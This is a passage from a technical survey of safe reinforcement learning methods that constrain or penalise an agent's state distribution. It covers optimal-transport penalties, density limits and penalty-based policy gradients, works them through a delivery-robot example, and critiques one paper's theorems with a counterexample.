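The alternative is to change the policy in small steps and update the penalties along the way. *f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) recalculates the penalties from each new batch of runs and limits how far the policy can move before the next batch, because penalties based on an older policy soon become inaccurate. The algorithm in *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) updates its estimate of the state distribution, and therefore the reward, after every action.

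### State and action targets as unbalanced optimal transport

Givchi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally-Constrained Policy Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, ask the designer for two targets. One is a distribution $q$ over states. The other is a distribution $\eta$ over actions, which sets how often the agent should take each action overall, regardless of where it is. Their objective is

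$$\max_{\mu}\;\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a)-\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Div}(d_\mu,q)-\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Div}(\eta_\mu,\eta),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the occupancy measures that policies can produce, and $d_\mu$ and $\eta_\mu$ are its state and action shares. Despite the word "constrained" in the title, these are penalties.

The connection to optimal transport comes from reading the occupancy measure as a transport plan, a matrix with a row for each state and a column for each action. Each entry is the amount of probability that the policy moves from a state to an action, and the cost of moving it is the negative reward. Unbalanced transport penalises mismatches between the row and column totals and their two targets instead of requiring an exact match, which the flow condition may make impossible. The transport runs from states to actions, so the method doesn't measure how far apart two states are.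 The experiments use KL for both penalties, so the penalty on each state is the one in the KL row of the table above.

To solve the problem, Givchi and colleagues rewrite it as

$$\min_\mu\; D_\Gamma(\mu\,|\,\xi)+\sum_i \phi_i(\mu).$$

Here $D_\Gamma$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap at $\mu$ between a convex function $\Gamma$ and its tangent plane at $\xi$. If $\Gamma(\mu)$ is the sum of $\mu\log\mu$, the gap is the KL divergence. The reference point $\xi$ is $e^{r/\tau}$, which is large for state-action pairs with a high reward, so keeping $\mu$ close to $\xi$ means earning reward while keeping some randomness. A small $\tau$ makes the reward dominate. The functions $\phi_i$ are the state penalty, the action penalty and a function that is zero when $\mu$ satisfies the flow condition and infinite otherwise.

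Dykstra's algorithm handles these three functions in turn. At each step, it corrects for what it changed the last time it handled that function, then finds a measure that is close to the current one and makes the function small. With a weight $k$ on the state penalty, the first such step moves each state's share from $d(s)$ to $(d(s)\,q(s)^k)^{1/(1+k)}$, a weighted geometric mean of the current share and the target. For the robot with $p = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, this lowers the ledge's share from 0.244 to 0.049 and F's from 0.024 to 0.016. No policy can produce these shares, because F's is now almost a third of the ledge's, and under every policy it is exactly a tenth. The flow step then finds the nearest measure that a policy can produce, which requires solving a smaller optimisation problem with one unknown per state.

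This version needs a table of all state-action pairs and knowledge of the reward and the transition probabilities. For larger problems, the paper derives an actor-critic version, in which one learned function (the actor) chooses actions and others (the critics) evaluate them. The actor-critic version needs only samples from an existing policy and from the two target distributions. A standard duality replaces each penalty with a maximum over a new function, $u(s)$ for the states and $v(a)$ for the actions. The algorithm learns these functions alongside the policy, and the agent's effective reward becomes $r-\lambda_1 u(s)-\lambda_2 v(a)$. At the optimum, $u(s)$ equals the derivative $g(s)$, so the algorithm learns the charges instead of calculating them from an estimate of $d$. Methods that limit each state separately also learn charges, as one multiplier per state.

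The reported experiments all use Dykstra's algorithm on a small grid world, and none tests the actor-critic version. The agent can move in four directions and slips sideways 20% of the time. One square gives a reward of 1 and another a penalty of 1.

In the experiment most relevant to safety, Givchi and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn caution from a target state distribution. They first raised the penalty from 1 to 10, which produced a risk-averse policy. They then restored the original penalty and used that policy's state distribution as the target. The agent learned the risk-averse policy again, although the reward no longer encouraged it. When the target was only the policy's action shares, the agent matched them but behaved quite differently from the risk-averse policy.

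Action targets can even lead an agent into danger. One target allowed only "up" and "right", in equal shares. In one corner, the agent could move right into the wall, which would rarely incur the penalty but would never get it out, or move up, most likely into the penalty square. It moved up because a slip might eventually take it towards the reward.

Another test put 90% of the target on a single square and made the state penalty dominate everything else. The agent stayed near that square by repeatedly walking into walls. The error never reached zero, since no policy could produce the target. With $k$ close to 20, the algorithm switched back and forth between the target and the reachable measures until it failed with a division by zero. The cause is visible in the robot example, where the state step at $k = 20$ moves the ledge's share from 0.244 to 0.012, almost all the way to the target,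 and the flow step then has to undo the parts that no policy can achieve. A designer who raises the weight until the penalty acts like a hard limit can therefore end up with no policy, unless the target came from a real policy, as in the risk-averse experiment.

### A penalty that begins at the limit

The penalties so far apply to any departure from the target, however small. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He use one that is zero until the policy exceeds a limit. Their method, Policy Gradient Penalty (PGP), minimises

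$$-H(\mu_\pi)+\beta\,\bigl[\mathcal{R}(\mu_\pi)\bigr]_+^2,$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and zero otherwise. $H$ is the entropy of the occupancy measure, so the agent's task is to explore as widely as possible and the limit alone has to hold it back. The function $\mathcal{R}$ can be a divergence from a reference policy's occupancy measure minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, or an expected cost minus a budget.

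Squaring the violation solves the problem from the first section, where a penalty on total variation sent the robot to one extreme or the other instead of to the $p \approx 0.18$ that a limit of 0.1 gives. With the penalty $\beta[\mathrm{TV}-0.1]_+^2$ and the same task reward, the robot stops where the marginal penalty equals the marginal gain in reward, at a total variation of $0.1 + 0.123/\beta$. This gives $p \approx 0.21$ for $\beta = 10$ and $p \approx 0.19$ for $\beta = 100$. The robot always ends up slightly over the limit, because the marginal penalty is zero at the limit.

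In each round, PGP samples a batch of runs and estimates the occupancy measure from them. It then calculates a penalty for every state-action pair, equal to the derivative of $\mathcal{R}$ multiplied by $2\beta$ and the current violation, and takes one policy gradient step using the same runs. This reuse biases the gradient because an unrepresentative batch distorts both the penalties and the gradient estimate, but the paper proves that larger batches limit this bias.

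The main theorem covers the final policy from training. Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the average over all policies from training, so one policy's violation could be offset by another's slack. To come within $\delta$ of the best possible entropy with an expected violation of at most $\delta$, PGP needs on the order of $1/\delta^6$ runs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is a million runs for $\delta = 0.1$ and a trillion for $\delta = 0.01$. The authors consider this bound conservative, and their grid-world experiments worked with batches of eight runs.

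The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least one policy that meets the limit, and strong duality, which here means that some finite penalty weight on violations would make the constrained optimum the best choice. It also assumes that small changes in the occupancy measure correspond to small changes in the policy's parameters. The paper verifies this last assumption for policies with one parameter per state and action when runs can start in any state. The delivery robot would therefore have to start some runs at the foot of the stairs.

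For divergence limits, the most restrictive assumption is that the derivatives of $\mathcal{R}$ are bounded and change gradually. Total variation violates it because its derivative jumps. KL violates it when a state's share reaches zero. The paper's entropy objective would have the same problem, so the paper adds a small constant inside the logarithm. The theorem doesn't cover the total exclusion of unsafe states described in the previous section, because that exclusion relies on KL becoming infinite.

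Two experiments limit the distance to a reference policy. In a grid world with holes, the reference policy goes along the top edge and then down to the goal. The limit applies to the Euclidean distance between the two policies' occupancy measures. As the limit rises from 0 to 1, the learned policy moves further from the reference and its entropy increases. Limiting this distance offers weak protection when many state-action pairs are unsafe. If the reference avoids $k$ unsafe pairs, a limit $b$ guarantees only that the agent spends at most $b\sqrt{k}$ of its time in them, which is 40% for four pairs and $b = 0.2$.

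In PointMass, a simulated point moves around a flat area, and the reference policy always steers it to the centre. PGP explored under KL limits of 2, 20 and 200, and covered the area more evenly as the limit increased. These values are reasonable for adjusting exploration but would be very loose as safety limits. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in some region, a KL limit of 2 allows the agent to spend up to 39% of its time there, and a limit of 7 or more allows it to stay there permanently.

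Wolf and colleagues also tested PGP on SafeCartpole, where the constraint limits a cost instead of a divergence. The agent has to explore the movements of a cart with a hanging pole, which requires swinging the pole up, while keeping the cart within two units of the centre. They compared PGP with a primal-dual method, which adjusts the penalty for violations during training. Over the last 500 rounds of training with five random seeds, 94% of PGP's policies met the cost limit to within 0.01, compared with 53% for the primal-dual method. PGP also kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86% of cases, compared with 42%. Late in training, its policies moved up to the cost limit because this let them swing the pole up faster. Designers should therefore expect a trained agent to use all the cost it is allowed, and set the limit with this in mind.

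### Estimating the distribution in continuous spaces

Every penalty depends on $d(s)$, which the algorithm has to estimate from runs. It can count visits when there are only a few states, but counting doesn't work for a cart with a continuous position and speed, which almost never returns to exactly the same state. Wolf and colleagues call this estimation "the main bottleneck" in continuous spaces. They fit a mixture of 16 bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to the visited states and multiply the result by the policy's action probabilities. In PointMass, they also fit a mixture to the reference policy's states, so the KL limit there applies to the divergence between two estimates. Their convergence theorem does not extend to this setting.

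The probabilities of rare states are the hardest to estimate, and unsafe states should be rare. This problem arises even for the delivery robot, which has only four states. At $p = 0.02$, about 46% of batches of eight 100-step shifts contain no fall. In those batches, the estimated share of F is zero, and the algorithm gets no information about how large the penalty for a fall should be. A smooth density model will assign F some probability anyway, but that probability depends more on the shape of the model than on any observed fall.

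Agarwal and colleagues use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each visited state, and they replace target probabilities of zero with a small positive number to keep the penalties finite. Lee and colleagues prove that their approach works if the density model can represent the state distribution of every policy, which is a strong assumption for a robot with a camera.

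*CEM* (Yang and Spaan, 2023) does not use a density model because such models scale poorly to complex environments. It estimates entropy from the distance between each sampled state and its nearest neighbours, and uses a similar estimate of KL to limit how much the policy changes in each update. These estimates describe the whole sample and do not provide a density for each state. A classifier trained to distinguish the policy's states from the target's can also estimate the ratio $d(s)/q(s)$ directly, which is the usual approach when the target is a trusted policy.

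Lin and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities depend in a simple way on a short list of known features, so the algorithm only has to estimate average feature values, however many states there are. The number of runs needed for an accuracy of $\delta$ then grows as $1/\delta^4$, or as $1/\delta^2$ if the algorithm reuses old runs and accepts a small additional error. They also assume that the penalty for each state-action pair depends only on that pair's own probability. A smoothed version of KL satisfies this assumption, but the Wasserstein distance does not, because moving probability between some states can change the Kantorovich potential at others.

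## Upper and lower limits on how often each state is visited

A divergence adds up the mismatches in all states, so a policy can offset extra time in an unsafe state by matching the target more closely in other states. In *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and colleagues prevent this by giving each state its own lower and upper limits. A designer who worries only about falls can limit the time at F and leave the other three states unconstrained.

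### The problem and its predecessors

With $\rho_\pi(s)$ as the unnormalised density from the first section, the agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho_{\min}(s)\le\rho_\pi(s)\le\rho_{\max}(s)\ \text{ for every } s,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. A floor of zero or an infinite ceiling leaves a state unrestricted on that side.

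Density constraints predate the work of Qin and colleagues, who present them as a new problem. *Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with State Constraints* (El Chamie and Açıkmeşe, 2015) puts a ceiling on the probability of each state at every time step, for example to keep search vehicles from entering dangerous regions too often. A ceiling at every step is stricter than the same ceiling on an average. If the delivery robot starts at the depot, its probability of being at F peaks at $0.1p$ on the second step, so a ceiling of 0.01 at every step requires $p \le 0.1$, while the same ceiling on the long-run share allows $p \approx 0.20$.

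Atia and colleagues set a lower and an upper limit on the long-run share of time spent in a labelled set of states, a formulation they credit to Velasquez, and solve the problem by linear programming. Chen and Ames (2019), in *Duality between density function and value function*, had already solved problems with upper limits on density by the same alternating scheme that Qin and colleagues use. Both methods start from a known model of the environment. Qin and colleagues contributed an algorithm that learns from sampled runs alone.

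### From limits to an adjusted reward

The algorithm attaches two multipliers to each state, neither of which can be negative. The agent pays $\sigma_+(s)$ for each visit to a state whose ceiling matters and receives $\sigma_-(s)$ for each visit to a state whose floor matters. These adjustments enter the Q-function, which is the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards:

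$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sigma_-(s)-\sigma_+(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^\pi(s',a').$$

The duality between density and Q-function comes from two ways of calculating the same total return. One is to average the Q-values at the start of a run. The other is to multiply each state's density by its reward and add up the results, so a penalty on a state lowers the return in proportion to the density there.

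Qin and colleagues prove that the best policy for the adjusted reward is also the best policy within the limits if it stays within every limit and exactly reaches each limit that has a positive multiplier. These requirements are part of the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions from constrained optimisation. They suffice because any other policy within the limits visits the states whose reward was lowered no more often, and the states whose reward was raised no less often. The adjustment therefore adds at least as much to the other policy's return. If that policy's adjusted return is still no higher, its original return cannot be higher either.

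The algorithm searches for such multipliers as follows.

1. Set all multipliers to zero.
2. Train the policy on the reward $r+\sigma_--\sigma_+$ with a standard algorithm.
3. Run the policy and estimate its density in each state.
4. Change the multipliers in proportion to the violation, with step size $\alpha$:

$$\sigma_+\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\sigma_++\alpha(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\max})\bigr),\qquad \sigma_-\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\sigma_-+\alpha(\rho_{\min}-\rho_\pi)\bigr).$$

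5. Stop if the policy meets the conditions above. Otherwise return to step 2.

When the number of states is finite, step 3 estimates each state's density by counting visits. Given $N$ runs, a visit at time step $j$ adds $\gamma^j/N$ to the state's density. In continuous spaces, Qin and colleagues use kernel density estimation. They store the multipliers at a sample of states and interpolate between them.

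The choice of kernel matters when the upper limit is zero. Chen and Ames point out that a Gaussian kernel spreads some probability everywhere, so the estimated density in the unsafe region never reaches zero, even if the agent never goes there, and the multiplier would keep rising forever. They use the Epanechnikov kernel instead, which is zero beyond a fixed distance.

### Rounds with the delivery robot

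Suppose the designer puts a ceiling of 0.01 on the long-run share of F and no limits on the other states. The best policy within this limit takes the short route with probability 0.202 and earns an average reward of 0.327. With a step size of 100 and perfect training in every round, the algorithm proceeds like this:

| Round | Charge per step at F | Best $p$ | Share of F | New charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
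| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.048 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 3.76 | 0 | 0 | 2.76 |
| 3 | 2.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 1 | 0.048 | 5.52 |

In the first round, the robot always takes the short route and exceeds the ceiling by 0.038, which raises the penalty to 3.76. In the second, it always takes the detour and stays below the ceiling, so the penalty falls. By the fourth round, the short route again earns more adjusted reward than the detour. The correct penalty is 2.7. The best policy is $p=1$ when the penalty is lower and $p=0$ when it is higher. At exactly 2.7, every $p$ earns the same adjusted reward, so the robot has no reason to choose $p=0.202$ even when the penalty is correct.

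A smaller step size brings the multiplier closer to 2.7 but does not stop the policy from jumping between extremes. This is a general feature of such methods. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that several policies can be optimal at the correct multiplier and that some of them may violate the constraint.

The average over rounds does meet the requirement. In the long run, the robot uses $p=1$ in 21% of rounds and $p=0$ in the rest, so F's average share is exactly 0.01. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes how to get a single policy by averaging the occupancy measures. For the robot, the averaged shares are 0.100 at E and 0.495 at D, and dividing E's share by D's gives the required $p=0.202$. This works with a table of states and actions, but there is no equally simple way to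 average neural networks.

In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Averaging over several training runs made learning look stable, but within a single run the agent switched between walking normally and lying on the ground, often until the end of training.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Qin and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the correct multipliers even if the training in each round is imperfect. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest amount by which a trained policy falls short of the best adjusted return. The final multipliers then lie within $\lambda\sqrt{\epsilon/\mu}$ of an optimal set, and the dual value lies within $\xi\epsilon/\mu^2$ of its optimum, where $\lambda$ and $\xi$ are constants.

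The quantity $\mu$ measures how strongly the objective curves as a function of the density. The theorem requires $\mu$ to be positive, a property called strong convexity, but the expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so $\mu$ is zero. This is why the robot jumps between $p=0$ and $p=1$. Qin and colleagues suggest adding a strongly convex term when the condition fails. Their algorithm as stated has no such term, and adding one changes the problem. A weak term changes it only slightly but makes $\mu$ small, which loosens the guarantee. If the constants stay the same, reducing $\mu$ tenfold makes the bound on the dual value a hundred times larger.

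A small bonus for randomness can solve the robot's problem. Suppose the robot receives 0.01 times the entropy of its choice at each visit to the depot. With a charge of about 2.84 at F, $p=0.202$ is then the only best policy, and the rounds converge to it with a step size of 10. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses an entropy bonus to prove that the final policy converges under limits on expected totals. The fastest version of its method without a nested training loop needs on the order of $1/\delta^{3.5}$ policy updates for an error of $\delta$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

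The theorem of Qin and colleagues also assumes that each policy's density is known exactly, but the algorithm has to estimate it. At $p=0.202$, a batch of eight 100-step shifts contains about eight falls, give or take three. The estimated share of F therefore typically ranges from 0.006 to 0.014, and the charge keeps changing even though the policy is right. The theorem also bounds only the multipliers and the dual value, not how far a particular policy may exceed a ceiling.

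The theorem also does not guarantee safety during training. Qin and colleagues report occasional violations in the early rounds. This is expected because all charges start at zero, so the first round trains on the original reward. The delivery robot would begin by taking the short route every time, and the charge would rise only after the robot had fallen. Such a method needs a simulator or other protection if early violations are unacceptable.

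### Why a ceiling on F does not become a quota

If the target share for F is a quarter, the divergence grows when the robot falls too rarely. A ceiling on F instead allows every policy below it, including the one that never falls. Under the KL penalty from the previous section, a robot that fell less often than the target received a bonus for each step at F. With a ceiling, the algorithm never lets $\sigma_+$ drop below zero, so the penalty for a step at F can fall to zero but never become a bonus.

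This advantage depends on which states have ceilings. Since the shares sum to one, a ceiling on safe states can force the agent into unsafe ones. A ceiling of 0.49 on the depot forces the robot to take the short route on at least 41% of its trips, because only falls lengthen the round trip and reduce the depot's share. Suppose the designer uses the earlier target of 0.49, 0.01, 0.49 and 0.01 for D, E, T and F as ceilings. The ceiling on the ledge then allows the short route on at most 2% of trips, so no policy satisfies all four limits.

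A lower limit requires the policy to visit a state at least a set number of times, which can be useful. In one experiment, delivery vans travel through a network of service points to a shipping centre, and each point needs a minimum number of visits. Without lower limits, the lowest-cost policy sends the vans straight to the centre, and they collect nothing along the way. A lower limit on a hazardous state would require the policy to visit it, which an upper limit alone does not.

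Ceilings on single states also do little to limit the time an agent spends in a large unsafe region. If the region has 1,000 small cells, each with a ceiling of 0.001, the agent may spend all its time there. Atia and colleagues avoid this by limiting the total share of time spent in a set of states. Qin and colleagues state that any limit on an expected cost is a special case of a density constraint. That is true for constraints on weighted sums of densities, but not for the formulation above, which limits each state separately.

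### Experiments and the converted thresholds

The experiments compare the density method with three algorithms that limit an expected cost. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) keeps each policy update within the cost limit, and projection-based CPO (PCPO) improves the reward first and then moves the policy back within the limit. Reward constrained policy optimisation (RCPO) subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight during training. Qin and colleagues used networks of equal size for all methods, averaged the results over ten independent trials, and wrote their own version of RCPO because no official code was available.

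The largest density task is the routing of electric vehicles in Manhattan, on a road network with 1,024 intersections and 137 charging stations. At each intersection, a vehicle chooses a direction, and at a station it also chooses how long to charge. It is penalized for distance and receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal. The task sets upper limits on the density of vehicles at the stations and the density of states with little remaining energy. These limits conflict, because longer charging keeps the batteries fuller but occupies the stations.

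All four methods met the energy requirement. Only the density method stayed within the station limits, and it also earned the highest reward. The density comes from 2,000 separate runs with one vehicle each, so it measures average use of a station, not how many vehicles would arrive at the same moment.

In the second density task, an electric motor has to follow a changing target speed without overheating, with upper limits on the density of high-temperature states. The density method again earned the highest reward of the methods compared while respecting the limits. When the motor became hot, the density method reduced the power even if the target speed stayed high, whereas RCPO only stopped increasing the power, so the motor remained hot and exceeded the density limit.

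In the crop-spraying task, a drone flies over five areas that need different amounts of pesticide. It sprays at a constant rate, so the amount depends on how long it stays over each area. The density method treated the largest share of the land correctly and finished in the fewest steps. In two further layouts, it met the pesticide limits about as well as RCPO, but faster. The reward already included a bonus when the amount of pesticide entered the required range and a penalty when it left, so the limits were not the only source of the desired behaviour.

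The baselines in these comparisons cannot accept density limits, so Qin and colleagues converted the limits into cost thresholds using the duality of Chen and Ames. The conversion is exact for a single state, but for 137 stations it is exact only if every station has its own cost and threshold. With a combined threshold, empty stations could offset crowded ones, so a baseline could meet the threshold while exceeding the limit at several stations. Qin and colleagues do not say which version the baselines received or list the converted thresholds. The instructions for their published code cover the vehicle, drone and motor tasks with the limits on or off, but not the baselines. It is therefore unclear how much of the advantage comes from the algorithm and how much from the conversion.

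The standard benchmarks are a better test because their constraints were originally expected costs. The density method received the converted limits on three locomotion and collection tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and two driving tasks from Safety-Gym, a benchmark with hazards on the ground. In one task, a point-shaped agent collects apples while keeping its probability of picking up bombs below a threshold. The density method generally earned more reward than the baselines while meeting the thresholds. In the hardest locomotion task, in which a four-legged "ant" follows a circle, the method earned less reward than PCPO for the first 400 updates and more afterwards. These results suggest that the method is competitive on ordinary cost constraints. But averages over ten trials cannot rule out the oscillations that Moskovitz and colleagues found within single training runs.

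The van experiment tests the multiplier update on its own by comparing it with a random search that draws sets of multipliers, keeps the best and repeats. With 10 service points and a floor of 0.1, the density method found a valid policy in 1.35 seconds, while the random search took 164. With 100 points and a floor of 0.5, the density method took 154 seconds, and the random search found nothing within the 600-second limit. The update rule is thus an efficient way to find many multipliers at once.

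### Limits instead of costs

Qin and colleagues argue that density constraints avoid the slow work of designing and tuning a cost function. Such constraints do help the designer, because a share of time has a clear meaning and the algorithm finds the penalties itself. But someone still has to decide which states are unsafe and choose a limit for each. An upper limit of 0.01 on F allows a robot with $p=0.202$, which falls at least once in about 63% of 100-step shifts. Keeping that probability below 1%, the earlier goal, requires a limit of about 0.0001, and finding this number takes the same analysis as setting a budget for falls.

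Qin and colleagues acknowledge that an upper limit on how often a single state is visited is equivalent to a limit on the expected total of a cost that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. Their Mars rover experiment illustrates this. The rover has to limit its time in one dangerous area, and the density method and RCPO both met the limit while using similar amounts of energy.

The argument for constraining densities is that thousands of states with different limits would require thousands of cost functions, each with its own value function to learn. This is a burden for methods that estimate every expected cost separately, but not for a method that adds all the penalties to one reward and calculates every violation from the same visit counts. The density algorithm does this, and a cost-based method could too, with one cost per state.

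## An optimal-transport penalty towards a risk profile

A ceiling on visits applies to each state separately, regardless of how close that state is to danger. Baheri instead has the designer describe the whole state distribution that a safe agent should have, and penalizes the agent for the transport cost between its own distribution and this target. Baheri also gives four theorems and a learning rule. One theorem is useful to a designer, two are true but have almost no bearing on safety, and one is false. The learning rule leaves the agent's preferred actions unchanged in any task that never ends.

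### The objective

Baheri's agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G]-\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(d_\pi,q),$$

where $G$ is the discounted return, $d_\pi$ is the long-run state distribution and $q$ is the target, which Baheri calls a risk distribution. $\mathrm{OT}$ is the cost of the cheapest transport plan when moving a unit of probability from $s$ to $s'$ costs the squared distance $\|s-s'\|^2$.

Squaring the distance makes the transport cost of short moves very small. On the delivery robot's floor plan, the foot of the stairs is 0.1 from the ledge, so moving a unit of probability between them adds only 0.01 to the transport cost. With a target of one half at the depot and one half on the ledge, the robot that always takes the short route has a transport cost of 0.024, and its falls account for 2% of that. The robot that never falls has a transport cost of 1.0. With plain distance, the falling robot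 was already closer to this target by a factor of 35, and squaring raises the factor to 41.

The name "risk distribution" can also mislead, because the target has to put most of its weight on safe states. Baheri intends a low transport cost to mean that the agent visits those states, but forms the distribution from a risk value for each state without giving a formula. Suppose a designer assigns a risk of 1 to the foot of the stairs, 0.1 to the ledge and 0 to the other states, and scales these values to sum to one. The target would then put 91% of its weight on the foot of the stairs, and the penalty would pull the robot towards it.

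### What the four theorems establish

Theorem 1 is the claim from the first section that the policy with the lowest transport cost is "safer", where "safer" means closer to the target. The proof is by contradiction, since a safer policy would need a cost below the lowest cost. This argument works for any target, so if a designer put the whole target on the foot of the stairs, the "safest" robot would be the one that takes the short route on every trip.

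Theorem 2 compares the best value of the objective with and without the penalty. The penalty is never negative, so including it cannot raise the best value. The same holds for any non-negative penalty, including one for avoiding the stairs, and the result doesn't show which policy the agent will choose. The proof also uses a different objective from the one above, because it subtracts $\lambda\,\mathrm{OT}(d_\pi,q)$ at every step instead of once. With discounting, these penalties add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the single penalty, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ the same $\lambda$ produces a penalty a hundred times larger.

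Theorem 3 is more useful. It states that raising $\lambda$ never moves the optimal policy further from the target. Let $\lambda_1 > \lambda_2$, and write $J_1$ and $D_1$ for the return and transport cost of the best policy under $\lambda_1$, and $J_2$ and $D_2$ for those of the best policy under $\lambda_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own coefficient:

$$J_1-\lambda_1D_1\ge J_2-\lambda_1D_2,\qquad J_2-\lambda_2D_2\ge J_1-\lambda_2D_1.$$

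Adding the two inequalities gives $(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)(D_2-D_1)\ge 0$, so $D_1\le D_2$. This argument holds for a penalty on any divergence, not just optimal transport. Baheri's proof ends by showing that one policy is "at least as good" as another, which does not contradict the other's optimality. A strict version of the same inequality completes the proof.

A designer can therefore use $\lambda$ to control how close the state distribution is to the target. Whether increasing $\lambda$ also makes the robot safer depends on the target and the distances. Suppose the reward for the detour is 0.95 instead of 0.6, so that the robot gets more reward by avoiding the stairs, and the designer keeps the target of one half at the depot and one half on the ledge. With average reward per step as the return, the robot takes the detour on every trip while $\lambda$ is below 0.045, and never falls. Above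 that value, it takes the short route on 95% of trips and spends 4.5% of its steps at the foot of the stairs. The transport cost falls from 1.0 to 0.023, as Theorem 3 predicts, even though the robot is now less safe.

### A counterexample to the fourth theorem

Baheri defines a set $B_\delta$ of states within transport cost $\delta$ of the target. The natural reading is that a state belongs to this set if the transport cost from a distribution with all its weight on that state to the target is at most $\delta$. According to Theorem 4, the policy closest to the target also maximises the expected number of visits to $B_\delta$.

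A counterexample to this has three states, at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The agent can move from any state to any other or stay where it is, and the target distribution puts half its weight on 0 and half on 2.

| Policy | Transport cost to the target | Share of time in state 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate between 0 and 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in state 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay in state 0 | 2 | 0 |

State 1 is the state nearest to the target, because half of its probability would move one unit to each side, at a total cost of 1. From state 0, half the probability stays put and the other half moves a squared distance of 4, so the total cost is 2. State 2 has the same cost by symmetry. For any $\delta$ of at least 1 and below 2, $B_\delta$ therefore contains only state 1. The policy closest to the target matches it exactly and never visits state 1, so it makes no visits to $B_\delta$, whereas under the theorem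 it would make the most.

The proof has two errors. The first is the claim, attributed to the triangle inequality, that the agent's visit frequencies over any finite number of steps are at least as close to the target as its long-run distribution. An agent that starts in state 0 and then alternates is a counterexample, with a transport cost of 2 after its first step and 0 in the long run. Squared distance also violates the triangle inequality, since moving directly from state 0 to state 2 costs 4 but moving through state 1 costs a total of 2. The second error is that the proof includes the inequality about visits without deriving it from the earlier steps.

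The theorem also fails with plain distance. Suppose the target puts 60% of its weight on state 0 and 40% on state 2. State 0 is then the nearest state, and an agent maximizes its visits there by never leaving. The policy that matches the target spends only 60% of its time there. In general, a policy that matches a target covering several states must spend some time away from the nearest one.

Suppose states 0 and 2 in the example are safe platforms and state 1 is a pit between them. An agent that stays in the pit forever has a transport cost of 1, while an agent that stays on one platform forever has a cost of 2. By the definition in Theorem 1, the agent in the pit is safer. An agent that can match the target will avoid the pit, but one that cannot cross between the platforms receives a lower penalty for staying in the pit than for staying on either platform.

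### A penalty that is the same in every state

To train an agent, Baheri modifies Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from each action in each state and corrects it after every step. The modified correction is

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[R(s,a)-\lambda C(s)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the next state. The agent then prefers the action with the highest $Q(s,a)$ in each state.

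Baheri describes $C(s)$ as the transport cost "from state $s$" but defines it as $\mathrm{OT}(d_\pi,q)$, the cost for the whole distribution. This value does not depend on $s$, so the agent receives the same penalty at the foot of the stairs as at the depot. Zhu and colleagues also note that Baheri does not specify how to divide the cost among the states.

In a task that continues forever, a constant penalty of $\lambda C$ per step has no lasting effect on behaviour. If $Q$ solves the original problem, then $Q-\lambda C/(1-\gamma)$ solves the problem with the penalty. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda C=0.05$, every Q-value falls by 0.5. The differences between actions stay the same, so the agent prefers the same actions however large $\lambda$ is.

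During training, the penalty can temporarily encourage the agent to try new actions, including dangerous ones. If all Q-values start at zero, the penalty first lowers those that the agent updates often, so rarely tried actions look better.

In a task that ends, the constant adds a penalty of $\lambda C$ at every step. Suppose one route to the goal takes five steps past a stairwell and another takes nine steps around it. Without discounting, the constant penalizes the longer, safer route by $4\lambda C$ more than the shorter one. If a fall ends the task, falling also avoids this penalty on all later steps.

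The total transport cost is a reasonable score for comparing two complete policies, because each policy has its own $d_\pi$. Q-learning, however, compares the actions available in one state, so the penalty has to depend on how each action would change the transport cost, and a constant penalty does not.

### The charge each state should carry

The correct charge is the Kantorovich potential from the section on policy optimisation, which measures how the transport cost changes when the agent spends slightly more time in a state. With squared distance, the potential $\varphi$ comes from a pair of functions that solve

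$$\max_{\varphi,\psi}\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\varphi(s)+\sum_{s'}q(s')\,\psi(s')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \varphi(s)+\psi(s')\le\|s-s'\|^2 .$$

The delivery robot example shows how much the choice of penalty matters. Suppose the robot takes the short route half the time, and the target is the state distribution of a robot that always takes the detour, with half the probability at the depot and half on the detour. On the floor plan, the optimal transport plan moves 0.256 of the probability from the depot to the detour, 0.244 from the ledge to the depot and 0.024 from the foot of the stairs to the depot, for a total transport cost of 0.530. The table compares three ways of penalizing the robot for this cost, with the original reward of 0.6 for the detour.

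| Charge | Detour T | Depot D | Ledge E | Fallen F | $\lambda$ needed to prefer the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost in every state | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | 0.530 | none is enough |
| Average cost of moving the probability in that state | 0 | 0.525 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.247 |
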